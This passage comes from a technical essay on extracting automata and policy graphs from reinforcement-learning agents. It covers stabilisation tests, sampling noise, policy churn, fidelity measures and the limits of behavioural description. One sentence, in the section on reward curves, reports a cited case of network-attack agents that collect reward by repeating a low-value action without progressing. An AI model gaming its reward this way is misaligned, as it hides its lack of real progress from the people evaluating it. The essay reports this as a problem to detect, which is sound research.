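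The distance also doesn't reflect how similar two traces are. It is the same whether an agent adds one unnecessary move to its solution or adopts a completely different route. An edit distance such as the one Lange and Faisal used for their grammars would distinguish these cases.

### How much difference is noise?

With two routes, the total variation distance is simply the change in how often the agent takes the short one. Suppose the true rate is 0.9 at both checkpoints and the researcher records 100 independent episodes at each. The standard error of one estimated rate is

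$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}=0.03$$

and the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is √2 × 0.03, or about 0.04. In about 95% of such comparisons, the difference is below two standard errors, roughly 0.08. A change from 0.90 to 0.85 is therefore no evidence that the agent has changed, whereas a change from 0.9 to 0.1 is far too large to be noise.

The threshold depends on the rate and the amount of data. At a true rate of 0.5, it rises to about 0.14. Detecting a change of 0.02 from a rate of 0.9 would take about 1,700 episodes at each checkpoint.

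The distance expected from sampling error alone also depends on how many routes the agent uses. If an unchanging agent chooses among 20 equally likely routes, two recordings of 100 episodes will on average be about 0.24 apart, because total variation adds up the sampling errors for all the routes. No single threshold can therefore work for a whole training run. A distance of 0.24 may be only sampling error early on, when play is varied, but would be a clear sign of change later, when the agent uses fewer routes.

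These calculations cover only the variation from sampling episodes. If the extraction involves a recurrent network and *k*-means, both of which start from random numbers, it adds variation that has to be measured because no simple formula describes it.

### A test for stabilisation

To measure how much the automata differ when the agent hasn't changed, the researcher can freeze the agent at one checkpoint, record several separate sets of traces and run the whole extraction on each, with new random starting points. If 95% of the distances between the resulting automata are below 0.1, for example, a distance of 0.07 between successive checkpoints gives no reason to think that the strategy has changed. It is best to repeat this at an early and a late checkpoint, because their traces differ in variety.

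The comparison is fair only if all the automata are learned from the same number of episodes, with the same alphabet and extraction settings. Even then, Alergia may find more states in longer games because they give it more data. Exploration should be off, or at least fixed at the same rate. Corazza and colleagues paused training every 1,000 steps and let the agent play 50 episodes without exploration, using the same 50 random seeds each time. Each checkpoint therefore faced the same sequence of chance events, which removes some of the noise from the comparison.

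I would ask for several stable checkpoints in a row, say five, and decide on that number before looking at the automata. A single small distance isn't enough, because an agent that is still learning may happen to pause between two checkpoints. A 5% error rate also means that an unchanging agent will seem to change in one comparison out of 20, on average.

Even this rule can miss slow drift. If the rate of the short route falls by 0.04 at every checkpoint, each change is below the threshold of 0.08, but after ten checkpoints the rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. To catch this, the researcher should also compare every automaton with the first one in the stable stretch.

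All this describes one training run, and another run of the same algorithm may settle much later or never. Corazza and colleagues used 50 runs. When all 50 show the same result, they estimate the probability that a new run would also show it with an interval of 93% to 100%. If there are only three runs and all three agree, the same formula gives a lower limit of 44%.

An Aha! moment also requires a marked change before the stable stretch, and that needs a threshold as well. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out such thresholds for language models that write out their reasoning. There, an "Aha!" moment occurs when a model abandons its first approach to a problem midway through an answer and does better with another. The definition has three conditions:

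1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of its answers with a change of approach was below δ₂.
3. At the current checkpoint, answers with such a change are correct more often than the model's answers overall, by more than δ₃.

This event happens within one answer, unlike a change in strategy over the course of training. But the third condition would be a useful addition to IKE-XAI. Without it, an agent that switches from one eight-move solution of the three-disk puzzle to another and stays there would be counted as having an Aha! moment, even though it hadn't improved.

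### Stable automata in an agent that is still learning

An agent can pass this test and still be learning, contrary to the claim in *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* that "the agent no longer learns" once the automata are stable. Its Q-values can keep changing without affecting its behaviour, and later changes can reverse that behaviour.

Suppose the left corridor has a charging point that makes it worth 80, while the agent's value for the right turn has settled at 60. The agent starts with a value of 0 for the left turn. With a learning rate of 0.1, each walk to the left moves this value a tenth of the remaining way towards 80. The value is 59.7 after 13 walks and 61.7 after 14, so the agent then prefers the left.

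If the agent explores with probability 0.05, it goes left in one walk out of 40, so 14 walks to the left take about 560 episodes. A researcher who records its play every 50 episodes, with exploration turned off, would get about 11 identical automata in a row and then a different one. By my rule of five stable checkpoints, the researcher would have declared the strategy stable after 250 episodes. That would correctly describe the behaviour so far, but the agent was learning throughout, and this learning eventually reversed its choice.

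The length of the stable stretch alone can't rule this out, because the stretch would be even longer if the agent tried the better action less often or had a lower learning rate.

Reducing exploration (ε) over time, as many training programs do, can have a similar effect. If this program had set ε to zero after 300 episodes, the agent would have gone left seven or eight times, valued the left turn at about 44, and turned right from then on. Its automata would be stable and its learning would be over, but only because the schedule had stopped it from trying anything else. If the researcher records the agent while it explores, the falling ε also makes the traces more regular, so the automata seem to settle even when the agent's preferences haven't changed.

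In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, the opposite problem is more common. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a handful of learning updates to a standard deep Q-network playing Atari games changed its preferred action in a large fraction of situations. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value* (2024) describes one source of such changes. An update trains the network on a small batch of situations but also alters its outputs for other situations.

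Churn affects an automaton only if it changes actions that the agent takes in the recorded episodes. If it does, the automata may never settle, even when the agent has stopped improving. Repeated recordings at one frozen checkpoint don't reveal this variation, because the network isn't being updated. For a deep agent, the researcher should also compare checkpoints that are only a few updates apart. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may be useful as a hidden form of exploration. If so, setting ε to zero doesn't remove all of an agent's exploration.

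### Networks that were ready to switch before they did

Experiments on insight show how much can happen before behaviour changes. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2024), Löwe, Touzo and colleagues gave 99 people and 99 small neural networks the same task. The people saw a cloud of moving dots, coloured orange or purple, and had to press one of two keys. At first only the direction of movement, which was often hard to see, indicated the correct key. Later, without announcement, the colour also began to indicate the correct key.

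To identify sudden switches, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each participant's accuracy on the hardest trials and measured its steepness. They also tested control groups for which the colour never became useful, and counted a participant as having had an insight if their curve was steeper than the steepest in the control group. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people and 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly. Of the 49 people, 39 also said in a questionnaire that they had used the colour. Like repeated extraction from a frozen agent, the control group shows how large a change can appear when there is no real change to detect.

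The networks are simple enough to examine completely. Each has one input for motion, *x*ₘ, and one for colour, *x*꜀, and it multiplies each input by a weight *w* and a gate *g*. The sign of the sum determines the choice:

$$\hat{y}=\operatorname{sign}(g_m w_m x_m+g_c w_c x_c+\eta)$$

Here η is a small amount of random noise. Training adjusts the weights and gates by small, noisy steps after every trial. A penalty pushes the gates towards zero unless they are useful. While the colour is uninformative, its gate stays close to zero, so the colour has almost no influence on the choice, however large its weight.

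When the colour became informative, all the networks still had similar gates, but their weights differed. The average size of the colour weight was 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the others. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". They then took 99 new networks and set their weights to the average values of the networks that had switched, without changing the gates. The share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

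I think "knowledge" overstates what these early weights were. The colour had been random until then, so there was nothing to know about it, and the large weights came from noise in training. Without that noise, no network switched. The case for hidden learning is stronger just after the colour became informative. Within five trials, the networks that would later switch were already clearly adjusting their colour gates, but they took 175 trials on average to switch. For most of that time, their choices showed little sign of the coming switch.

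An automaton learned from the choices would not have shown this period either. The experiment is limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because the networks learned from the correct answer on every trial and made no sequences of moves. The sudden switches were also less common, at 18%, in networks with a hidden layer of 48 units. But a gradual learning rule was enough to produce a long period of steady behaviour followed by an abrupt change.

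### An automaton that settled before the policy did

TCIRL, the method of Corazza and colleagues, gives the clearest recent record of automata stabilising during training. Its automata describe a hidden cause in the task rather than the agent's strategy, so we can see the automata and the strategy stabilise at different times.

In one of the two tasks, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and treats a patient. The symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, after which they tend to improve. In the other task, the agent controls three traffic lights, and a certain rhythm of signals attracts extra traffic. The agent should bring about the hidden change in the first task and avoid it in the second, but it can't directly observe whether the change has happened.

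TCIRL starts with a one-state automaton that never indicates the change. Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, TCIRL stores the episode and uses a logical solver to find the smallest automaton that fits all the stored episodes. For example, a patient's symptoms can rise only before the cure, so a rise after the automaton has indicated the cure is a contradiction. At the same time, the agent uses ordinary Q-learning to learn which action to take in each combination of situation and automaton state.

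| | Gene therapy | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions per run (average) | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| No revision in any run after step | 80,000 | 29,000 |
| Length of training in steps | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| States in the final automaton | 5 | 7 |
| Change in return over the last 100,000 steps | less than 0.1 | +1.3 |

The last row shows that the traffic agents were still improving more than 370,000 steps after their automata had stopped changing. They also reversed their strategy along the way. Every agent first learned a policy that triggered the extra traffic in most episodes, then learned to avoid triggering it. It took until step 165,000 for all of them to stop. At the end, their average return was 64.2, still below the best possible policy's 68.3.

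None of this is a fault in TCIRL, because the rhythm that attracts traffic is the same whether or not the agent avoids it. But these results aren't evidence that strategies settle early.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect TCIRL's automata to settle. TCIRL keeps every contradiction it finds, so it never returns to an automaton it has rejected. Its candidates are never larger than the smallest correct automaton, and only finitely many automata are that small, so the revisions must end. Corazza and colleagues prove that the last automaton is correct for everything that can happen in an unfinished episode, provided the agent keeps exploring, the episodes are long enough and the evidence can expose every error. Automata of behaviour have no such guarantee, because an agent can always return to an earlier strategy.

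In the same experiments, Corazza and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks that saw the last four steps, for comparison. In the gene therapy task, 39 of the 50 networks fell at least once during the last 20 of 501 checkpoints from curing the patient in at least 90% of episodes to 20% or less. A researcher with only two or three checkpoints from this stretch could easily have found similar automata by luck and concluded that training was complete.

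### Reward curves and Q-values as cheaper signals

The reward curve is a reasonable first check and takes almost no extra work, because most training programs record the score anyway. If the score is still rising, as in the traffic task, the agent hasn't finished learning, whatever its automata look like. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it can't show a switch between two equally good routes. In the corridor with the charging point, the curve would stay flat, apart from noise, until the agent had changed its strategy.

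Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, argue that reward curves can even conceal problems. They study agents that learn to attack simulated computer networks of 12 to 500 machines. Such an agent may collect reward by repeating an action of little value, such as connecting to the same service again and again, without getting any further into the network. They propose following several quantities inside the agent during training:

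| What to look for | Signal |
|---|---|
| A settled preference for one action | Growing gap between its Q-value and those of the alternatives |
| Unstable learning | Large or strongly varying prediction errors |
| Adaptation to a change | A spike in prediction errors, then a quick recovery |
| Convergence | Steady Q-values and falling entropy |

The prediction error is the term in brackets in the Q-learning formula, and entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices among actions.

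Q-values would have given an early warning in the corridor, because the gap between the values for right and left shrinks from 60 to almost nothing during the 560 episodes in which the automaton stays the same. This early warning is their main advantage over any method based on moves, and checking them takes only a few lines of code. However, it requires access to the agent's values, which IKE-XAI does not need.

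The convergence signals can also mislead. Entropy falls when an agent has found a good strategy, but also when it has committed too early to a bad one, which Goel and colleagues call policy collapse. If the entropy calculation includes exploratory moves, entropy also falls simply because ε does. Steady Q-values may likewise result from a falling learning rate. In Corazza and colleagues' traffic experiments, the learning rate for each Q-value shrank with every update, from 1 to 0.05 after about 950 updates. When the researchers reset the rate once, early in the training of an agent that knew the hidden cause, the agent's average return over the first 100,000 steps rose by about one point, which suggests that the low rate had been limiting its learning.

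The Tower of Hanoi allows a better test than watching for steady values. The puzzle involves no chance, so a researcher can calculate the right-hand side of the Q-learning formula for every legal move without playing it. The three-disk puzzle has 76 such moves, leaving out those from the solved position. If the term in brackets is zero for all 76, no further episode can change any of these values, and the agent has finished learning in the strict sense. If the term isn't zero for some move, the agent can still learn about that move, though it may never try it again, and its strategy may not change if it does. A researcher could run this check at every checkpoint of a Q-learning agent like the one in IKE-XAI to see how long before or after the automata the Q-table settles.

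## How accurately does the automaton describe the agent?

A difference between two automata shows a change of strategy only if each automaton describes the agent well at the checkpoint it was learned from. An automaton's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the agent's behaviour. Researchers measure fidelity by comparing single moves, whole traces or returns, and an automaton can score well on one of these and badly on another.

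### Moves, traces and returns

Fidelity per move is the share of moves on which the description and the agent agree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which turns agents into readable rules, calculates it over a set of situations:

$$F=\frac{\text{situations where both policies choose the same action}}{\text{all situations in the set}}$$

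*ReShap* (2026) uses the same formula, which gives every situation equal weight. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues instead let the agent play for about 2,000 steps and count how often their description matches its actions. This gives more weight to situations the agent visits often.

The accuracy score can depend heavily on which situations are tested. Suppose a description of a trained Tower of Hanoi agent is correct in the seven situations where the agent moves during its shortest three-disk solution, and wrong everywhere else. It scores 100% on recorded play of that solution but 27% (7 of 26) over all the situations that need a move.

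An automaton learned only from moves does not take the agent's situation as input. To test it, a researcher feeds it the agent's moves so far and checks whether the symbol it rates most likely to come next matches the agent's next move.

Fidelity per trace is the share of complete episodes that the automaton reproduces without a mistake. It is stricter than scoring each step separately, and it suits agents that behave much the same way in every episode. If an agent's behavior varies, the researcher can calculate how probable its traces are under the automaton, or measure the total variation distance between the agent's and the automaton's distributions of traces.

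The third measure compares the agent's returns with those obtained when the automaton chooses the moves instead. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test for Cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The paper describes the agent with a policy graph, whose nodes are types of situation and whose arrows are labelled with actions and probabilities. The original agent kept the pole up for all 200 steps in 78.65% of episodes, and the graph did so in 78.16%.

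Despite their near-perfect match in score, the two players moved the cart rather differently. The correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26, though it was 0.55 for the effect on the pole. The graph also failed unusually often between steps 25 and 50.

A description can even score higher than the agent it describes. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together, Domènech i Vila and colleagues built "greedy" graphs that keep only the agent's most frequent action in each type of situation. In two of the five kitchens, these graphs consistently scored higher than the agents. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* likewise reports a decision tree that outperformed the original policy in *Ms. Pac-Man*. A higher score is useful to someone who wants a better player, but it is as much an error in fidelity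 as a lower score, because the description leaves out mistakes that the agent makes.

### What a good score looks like

A per-move score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The shortest three-disk solution, *bafbcdb*, has seven moves, three of which are *b*, so a one-state automaton that always predicts *b* agrees with 43% of the moves.

Fidelity also has a ceiling, because no automaton can perfectly predict an agent that explores. If the agent picks a random legal move with probability 0.05 and three moves are legal, the best possible prediction is right about 96.7% of the time. For an untrained agent that moves entirely at random, the ceiling is about 33%, so a perfect automaton's score would rise during training even though the automaton was equally good throughout. Researchers comparing fidelity across checkpoints should therefore measure each score against that checkpoint's ceiling,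 or use the probability of the traces instead.

### Testing on new traces

A prefix tree reproduces every trace it was built from, even if it describes the agent's next game badly. Agreement with the learning traces therefore shows only that the method has stored them. To test whether the automaton has captured a regularity, the researcher has to reserve some traces from the same checkpoint for testing only. Reserving whole episodes is best, because moves from the same episode resemble each other. If the researcher also uses the test score to choose the number of clusters or Alergia's α, the final score has to come from a third set of traces.

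Domènech i Vila and colleagues built each Overcooked graph from 1,500 episodes and then ran it on 500 fixed random seeds.

New traces test the automaton only if they differ from the old ones. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) compares its method with an earlier one that "attempts to memorize" pairs of situation and action. Memorising did not reduce fidelity in one simple grid task (called Gridworld in the 2022 paper and Cliffworld in the 2023 journal version), where the agent's play was predictable enough. Similarly, a trained three-disk agent with exploration turned off plays *bafbcdb* in every game. A chain of eight states would match it in a thousand new games, but the games after the first would provide no further evidence. Starting the test games from other positions would be more informative.

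### Errors from agent to network to automaton

IKE-XAI adds a recurrent network between the agent and the automaton, so errors can arise in two places. If the network disagrees with the agent on 5% of moves, and the automaton disagrees with the network on 5%, then the automaton can differ from the agent on at most 10% of moves, because it can differ only where at least one of these disagreements occurs. Agreement with the agent is therefore at least 90%. It may be higher if the two sets of errors overlap, but the two separate scores guarantee only 90%.

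Ninety per cent sounds good until the moves have to form a complete solution. If the automaton disagreed with the agent on 10% of moves, independently each time, the chance of reproducing a whole solution would be 0.9 multiplied by itself once per move:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Chance of reproducing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 48% |
| 4 | 15 | 21% |
| 6 | 63 | 0.1% |

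To reproduce the six-disk solution 95% of the time, the automaton would need to agree on about 99.92% of single moves.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an automaton that gets a move wrong after a certain history will usually get it wrong every time. Across many seven-move games, 90% agreement means an average of 0.7 errors per game. The share of games without errors could be as low as 30%, if no game contains more than one error, or as high as 90%, if every move is wrong in the games that contain errors. For 63-move games, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. A per-move score therefore can't replace a per-trace score, and researchers should report both.

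In a per-move test, the automaton always gets the agent's true history, even after a wrong prediction. When it plays by itself, one wrong move can lead to a situation that the agent never visited, where the automaton's later moves may be worse. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) gives an example from simulations of groups of language-model agents. In one test, a model that took account of the connections between agents predicted single steps better than a model based on the group average (log loss of 0.145 against 0.183, where lower is better), but its error over whole trajectories was larger (0.531 against 0.421).

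In the Reber grammar tests of the extraction method behind IKE-XAI, the networks were almost always right, but some of the automata rejected many valid sequences. Those tests measured acceptance of sequences rather than agreement on moves, but they suggest that extracting the automaton from the network loses more accuracy than the step before it. Measuring each step separately helps to locate errors, but a claim about how well the automaton describes the agent requires comparing the two directly.

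### Situations missing from the recordings

An agent that plays three-disk Tower of Hanoi perfectly from a fixed starting position visits only 8 of the 27 possible positions, so its automaton contains no information about the other 19. Even if the automaton matches every recorded game, a reader couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do if someone moved a disk halfway through.

An automaton can shrink because the recordings cover fewer situations, even if the agent's choice in each situation stays the same. For example, a researcher might record a trained agent first from many starting positions and then from only one. During training, the agent wanders less as its choices improve, so a reader can't tell from the number of states alone how much of the shrinkage comes from changed choices and how much from narrower coverage. It would help to report the number of distinct situations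 visited at each checkpoint and to use the same wide set of starting positions every time.

A researcher with access to the agent can avoid the problem by mapping its preferred move in every situation, as a Q-table allows. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) analyses such maps. Each situation has exactly one outgoing arrow, so every connected part of the graph contains exactly one cycle, and all its other situations lead into that cycle. The graph thus shows from which starting points the agent reaches its goal and from which it circles for ever.

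For the three-disk puzzle, the map might show that an agent that solves the puzzle perfectly from the usual start would move the smallest disk back and forth forever if it started from some neglected position. Recordings from the usual start would not show this behaviour. But the method needs the agent's policy and a deterministic environment.

Listing every situation is also impractical in larger tasks. The types of situation in Overcooked allow 37,324,800 combinations, though many probably can't occur. The policy graphs contained between 202 and 8,566 of them. When an agent following a graph reached a situation the graph didn't contain, it used the probabilities of a known situation that differed in only one respect, or moved at random if there was none.

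Domènech i Vila and colleagues report that graphs that kept all the agent's action probabilities spent at most 3.2% of their steps in unknown situations. Most greedy graphs spent even less, but one spent 30.6% of its steps in only 37 unknown situations, probably because it got stuck there. In such a case, the return mostly measures the emergency rule rather than the description.

Some researchers avoid surrogates because of such failures. Alicioglu and Sun, in *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, object that decision trees trained to imitate an agent don't explain its actual policy and aren't robust in unseen scenarios. They instead count recurring patterns of ball position, paddle position and action in *Pong*. One agent often kept its paddle still and waited for the ball, which they call a winning "defensive mode". Counting patterns in real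 games avoids the errors of an imitating model, but it can still miss behavior that those games don't show. Their table covers only two episodes per agent, and they don't test whether the patterns predict further play.

### Behaviour too rare to record

Even with a fixed starting position, recordings can miss something that the agent does only occasionally. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring in each episode, the probability that 100 independent episodes don't contain it is

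$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If a behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring in each episode, it takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With only 20 runs per machine, as in ATLAS, even a behaviour with a 5% chance per run would go unseen about 36% of the time.

A separate set of test traces doesn't reliably expose the gap. With 100 episodes for learning and another 100 for testing, the behaviour has a 13% chance of appearing in neither set and a 23% chance of appearing only in the test set. If it occurs once in the test set, the per-trace score falls by one percentage point, to 99%, which most researchers would be happy with.

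The same arithmetic limits what a researcher can conclude from a missing branch. If a behaviour doesn't occur in 100 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. So if a branch disappears between two checkpoints, the agent may still have the behaviour it represented.

Rare moves can also be important, like pressing the fire button in *Breakout*, which Koul and colleagues' discrete network failed to do. Measuring the return detects this omission better than counting matching moves, because the rest of the game depends on a move that is a tiny fraction of the total. If a rare behaviour doesn't affect the score, the return won't reveal its absence either.

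### How policy graphs trade size for fidelity

A smaller description treats different situations as one, which makes it less accurate if the agent acts differently in them. Researchers have studied this trade-off most directly with policy graphs, which group the situations the agent sees instead of the histories of its moves.

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) build "abstract policy graphs" from recorded transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation. They first discard every transition whose action the agent would no longer take in that situation. This lets them use data from earlier in training without mixing an old strategy into the description. They then group the remaining situations by the agent's action.

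A group may still contain situations with quite different prospects, so the method looks for features that affect the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward. All features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a certain tool. The importance of feature *f* in a group is

$$I_f=(q_0-q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the average values of the situations without and with the feature, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are their shares of the group. The method takes the group with the most important feature, ignoring the sign, and splits it by that feature. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold ε (unrelated to the exploration rate). Finally, it draws arrows between the groups, with probabilities based on how often the transitions lead from one to another.

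Suppose the agent loses one point per step and needs on average two steps to finish with a certain tool and five without it. If half the situations in the group include the tool, its importance is 3 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.5. This is above the threshold Topin and Veloso use, ε = 1, so the method splits the group. If only 1% of the situations include the tool, its importance is about 0.3, and the method doesn't split the group. The graph therefore tends to lose distinctions that matter in only a few situations. Because of the square root, the importance is never more than half the expected change in value when the feature changes, although Topin and Veloso interpret it as the whole change.

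The method was tested on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task in which some items require others as parts. The graphs were right about whether a feature mattered over 93% of the time with data on 10% of the situations where the task was unfinished, and 98.7% of the time with data on 80%. Their predictions of the agent's actions several steps ahead were consistently correct when the task involved no chance, but became steadily less accurate with each further step when it did. One reason is that the graph treats the next group of situations as depending only on the current group, even though situations in the same group can lead to different ones.

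The graphs stayed small as the task grew from 32 situations to more than a billion. Each added item doubled the number of situations, but the number of nodes rose more slowly than the number of items. This is encouraging, but the policies came from an exact planning method and the task is very regular. A half-trained agent that behaves inconsistently could easily need a larger graph.

CAPS, the method of McCalmon and colleagues, explicitly trades accuracy against size. It arranges the situations from fewer than 500 steps of play in a tree of clusters, and cutting the tree at a lower level gives a larger, more detailed graph. For each possible cut, CAPS adds the graph's error in predicting values, the average unpredictability of the agent's action within a cluster, and a penalty for each node, then chooses the cut with the smallest sum. Liu and colleagues found a point beyond which further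 nodes improved accuracy too little to be worth adding. Where that point falls depends on the size of the penalty, which someone has to choose.

In tests on five tasks, including Blackjack and Mountain Car, the fidelity of CAPS was similar to or better than that of two earlier methods, except on the grid task where memorising worked. In a user study, 163 people read graphs for Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With a CAPS graph, 70% identified both the car's current node and the agent's next action, compared with 16% for the next best method. The abstract reports a larger gap, 80% against 10%, based on the 20 slowest respondents in each group. Unlike the CAPS graph, the others had no verbal labels, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from differences in size or accuracy.

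### Choosing the predicates

The labels in CAPS come from predicates, simple statements about a situation such as "the car is at the bottom". Users supply the predicates, and the program attaches them after it has formed the clusters, so a badly chosen predicate makes the labels less useful but doesn't affect how accurately the graph describes the agent. Even an accurate graph can have a misleading label, because a predicate only needs to hold in a large enough share of a cluster's situations to appear in its label.

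Domènech i Vila and colleagues use predicates to define the nodes themselves, so a missing predicate can make the description wrong. Their full list for Overcooked has ten predicates, which cover what the agent and its partner are holding, the state of the pot, the direction of six kinds of object, and where the partner is. In most kitchens, agents that followed the graphs played well without any information about the partner. In one kitchen, where neither agent could reach everything it needed, they played well only when the predicates included the partner's position.

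The greedy graphs also depended more on good predicates. In another kitchen they failed, while graphs that kept all the action probabilities scored nearly as well as the original agents. If the predicates don't distinguish two situations that the agent treats differently, a greedy graph takes the same action in both, which may be disastrous in one of them. A graph that keeps the probabilities may still take the right action.

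Adding predicates can appear to lower fidelity even when it improves the description. In the simplest kitchen, going from the smallest set of predicates to the full set increased the graph from 475 nodes to 1,734 and raised the negative log-likelihood of the agents' own episodes from 880 to 1,042. The episodes became less probable because the graph has to predict the next situation as well as the action, and a more detailed situation is harder to predict. Researchers can therefore use likelihood to compare two graphs with the same predicates, but not to decide which predicates to use. Nor can they use it to compare automata with different alphabets.

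### Training an agent that is easier to describe

Abstract-Train-Abstract (*ATA*, 2025) changes the agent as well as the description. It starts from the observation that abstract policy graphs have higher fidelity when their clusters are larger. ATA first trains the agent on abstract situations, so that many detailed situations look the same to it from the start. After training, it groups the abstract situations so that all those in a cluster lead to the same action, which makes the action predictable from the cluster alone. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, had already used abstraction during training to make agents easier to verify formally.

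This is compatible with the finding in CAPS that more and smaller clusters improved accuracy, because the agents differ. CAPS describes an agent that may act differently in two similar situations, so a large cluster is likely to mix several actions. An agent trained on abstract situations can't distinguish between situations that share an abstraction, so its clusters can be large without mixing actions.

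*ATA* reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier methods, with competitive rewards. That is the largest gain, so the typical gain is smaller. In a user study, *ATA* improved people's predictions of the agent's actions by 35.7% on average.

These results don't help someone who already has a trained agent, or only a recording of its moves, because the method has to be used during training. The method also changes what a study of learning would observe, because an agent that sees the task more coarsely may go through different stages or switch strategy at a different time, even if its rewards are competitive. The graph would describe this agent more accurately, but it might not describe how the agent would have learned without the method.

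## What does an accurate automaton still leave unexplained?

If an automaton reproduces all of an agent's recorded traces, each with the right probability, someone who studies it can predict how the agent will play in similar games. They may still be wrong about why the agent plays that way and what it would do if the task changed.

### The same moves for different reasons

Imagine two agents that have learned the three-disk Tower of Hanoi and can see a coloured mark on one rod. Agent A tries to build the stack on rod 3, and agent B tries to build it on the marked rod. In every recorded game the mark is on rod 3, so both agents play *bafbcdb*, and a chain of eight states describes either perfectly. If someone moves the mark to rod 2, agent A still plays *bafbcdb*, but agent B plays *abdaefa*.

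A researcher can tell the agents apart by recording games with the mark on another rod. But nothing in the automaton indicates that the mark matters, because its alphabet contains only moves.

If the agents are tabular Q-learners, the difference in their goals may exist only in the programs that compute their rewards. Suppose their tables list only the positions of the disks. As long as the mark stays on rod 3, both rewards produce the same table, so both agents would keep playing *bafbcdb* after the mark moved. Only further training would separate them, and until then a researcher would find no difference in their moves or Q-values.

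Agents can also share a goal and compute their moves differently. Agent C plays a stored list of seven moves without looking at the disks, while agent D looks up each position in a table. After the first four moves of *bafbcdb*, the largest disk is on rod 3 and the other two are on rod 2. Suppose an experimenter makes the next move, *c*, for the agent, moving the smallest disk to rod 1. Agent C then tries to play *c* itself, which would put the middle disk on top of the smallest. Agent D plays *d* and *b* and finishes the puzzle.

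Agent E has no table and searches for the shortest solution before every move. If D and E both play perfectly from all 27 positions, even a complete map of their moves would fit both. A new rule could reveal the difference. If moves between rods 1 and 3 become illegal, the shortest solution takes 26 moves and passes through every position. Agent E can find it as soon as it knows the rule, but agent D has to learn a new table.

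The opposite readings of the *Pong* machines by Koul and colleagues and by Danesh and colleagues are a real example of this problem.

### The case for describing behaviour anyway

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, concede that studying a black box through its behaviour is "inherently limited". They cite Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, which attacked explanations of language that ignore what happens inside the speaker. They defend their approach on practical grounds, arguing that a description of behaviour can help people decide whether to trust a system and check that it performs safely. It is also available when nobody understands the agent's internals or the owner doesn't allow access to them.

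Bewley and Lawry's method records the situation, action and reward at every step and grows a decision tree that divides the space of situations into boxes. Within a box, the agent's action, its later return and the way the situation changes should all be similar. The method then counts how often the agent passes from one box to another, which gives a probabilistic automaton. Its states are regions of the task, unlike those of an automaton built from moves.

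They applied it to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, the best-performing policy in a public collection. They built a tree with 450 boxes from 100,000 recorded steps. The agent behaved asymmetrically, although the task is symmetrical. When it approached from the right, it flew a wider curve and occasionally missed the landing zone, so it had to shuffle along the ground. It also righted itself smoothly from a tilt to one side but tended to overshoot when tilted to the other. Anyone deciding whether to use this agent would want to know about these faults, even without knowing their cause.

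The same paper shows how easily knowledge from outside the recordings can enter an explanation. In a simpler task, a car drives along a road with a wall at each end. In one version, it earns reward for speed, a bonus of 1.5 for hitting the left wall and nothing for hitting the right one. The tree contains an isolated region in which the car accelerates to the right. Bewley and Lawry explain that the car cannot avoid hitting the right wall from there, so it can at least collect reward for speed on the way. This explanation is convincing, but it relies on the reward function, which they wrote themselves. Someone who had recorded only the car's movements would see this region as an odd exception.

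The method also produces explanations in words, such as that the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. These numbers are the edges of a box in the tree. They show accurately enough when the car accelerates, but "because" suggests that the car's controller contains such a rule, which it may not.

### Several strategies in one automaton

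At the early checkpoint of the corridor example, the agent turns left with probability 0.6. It may choose at random. Or a cleaning cart may block the right-hand corridor in 60% of walks, and the agent may turn left whenever the cart is there and right whenever the way is clear. Either kind of agent would produce the same moves in the same proportions, so the same automaton describes both.

This matters when researchers compare checkpoints. If the cart appears less often in the next recording, the probabilities change even though the agent's rule hasn't. A researcher can solve the problem by adding the cart to the alphabet, but only if they know that the cart matters.

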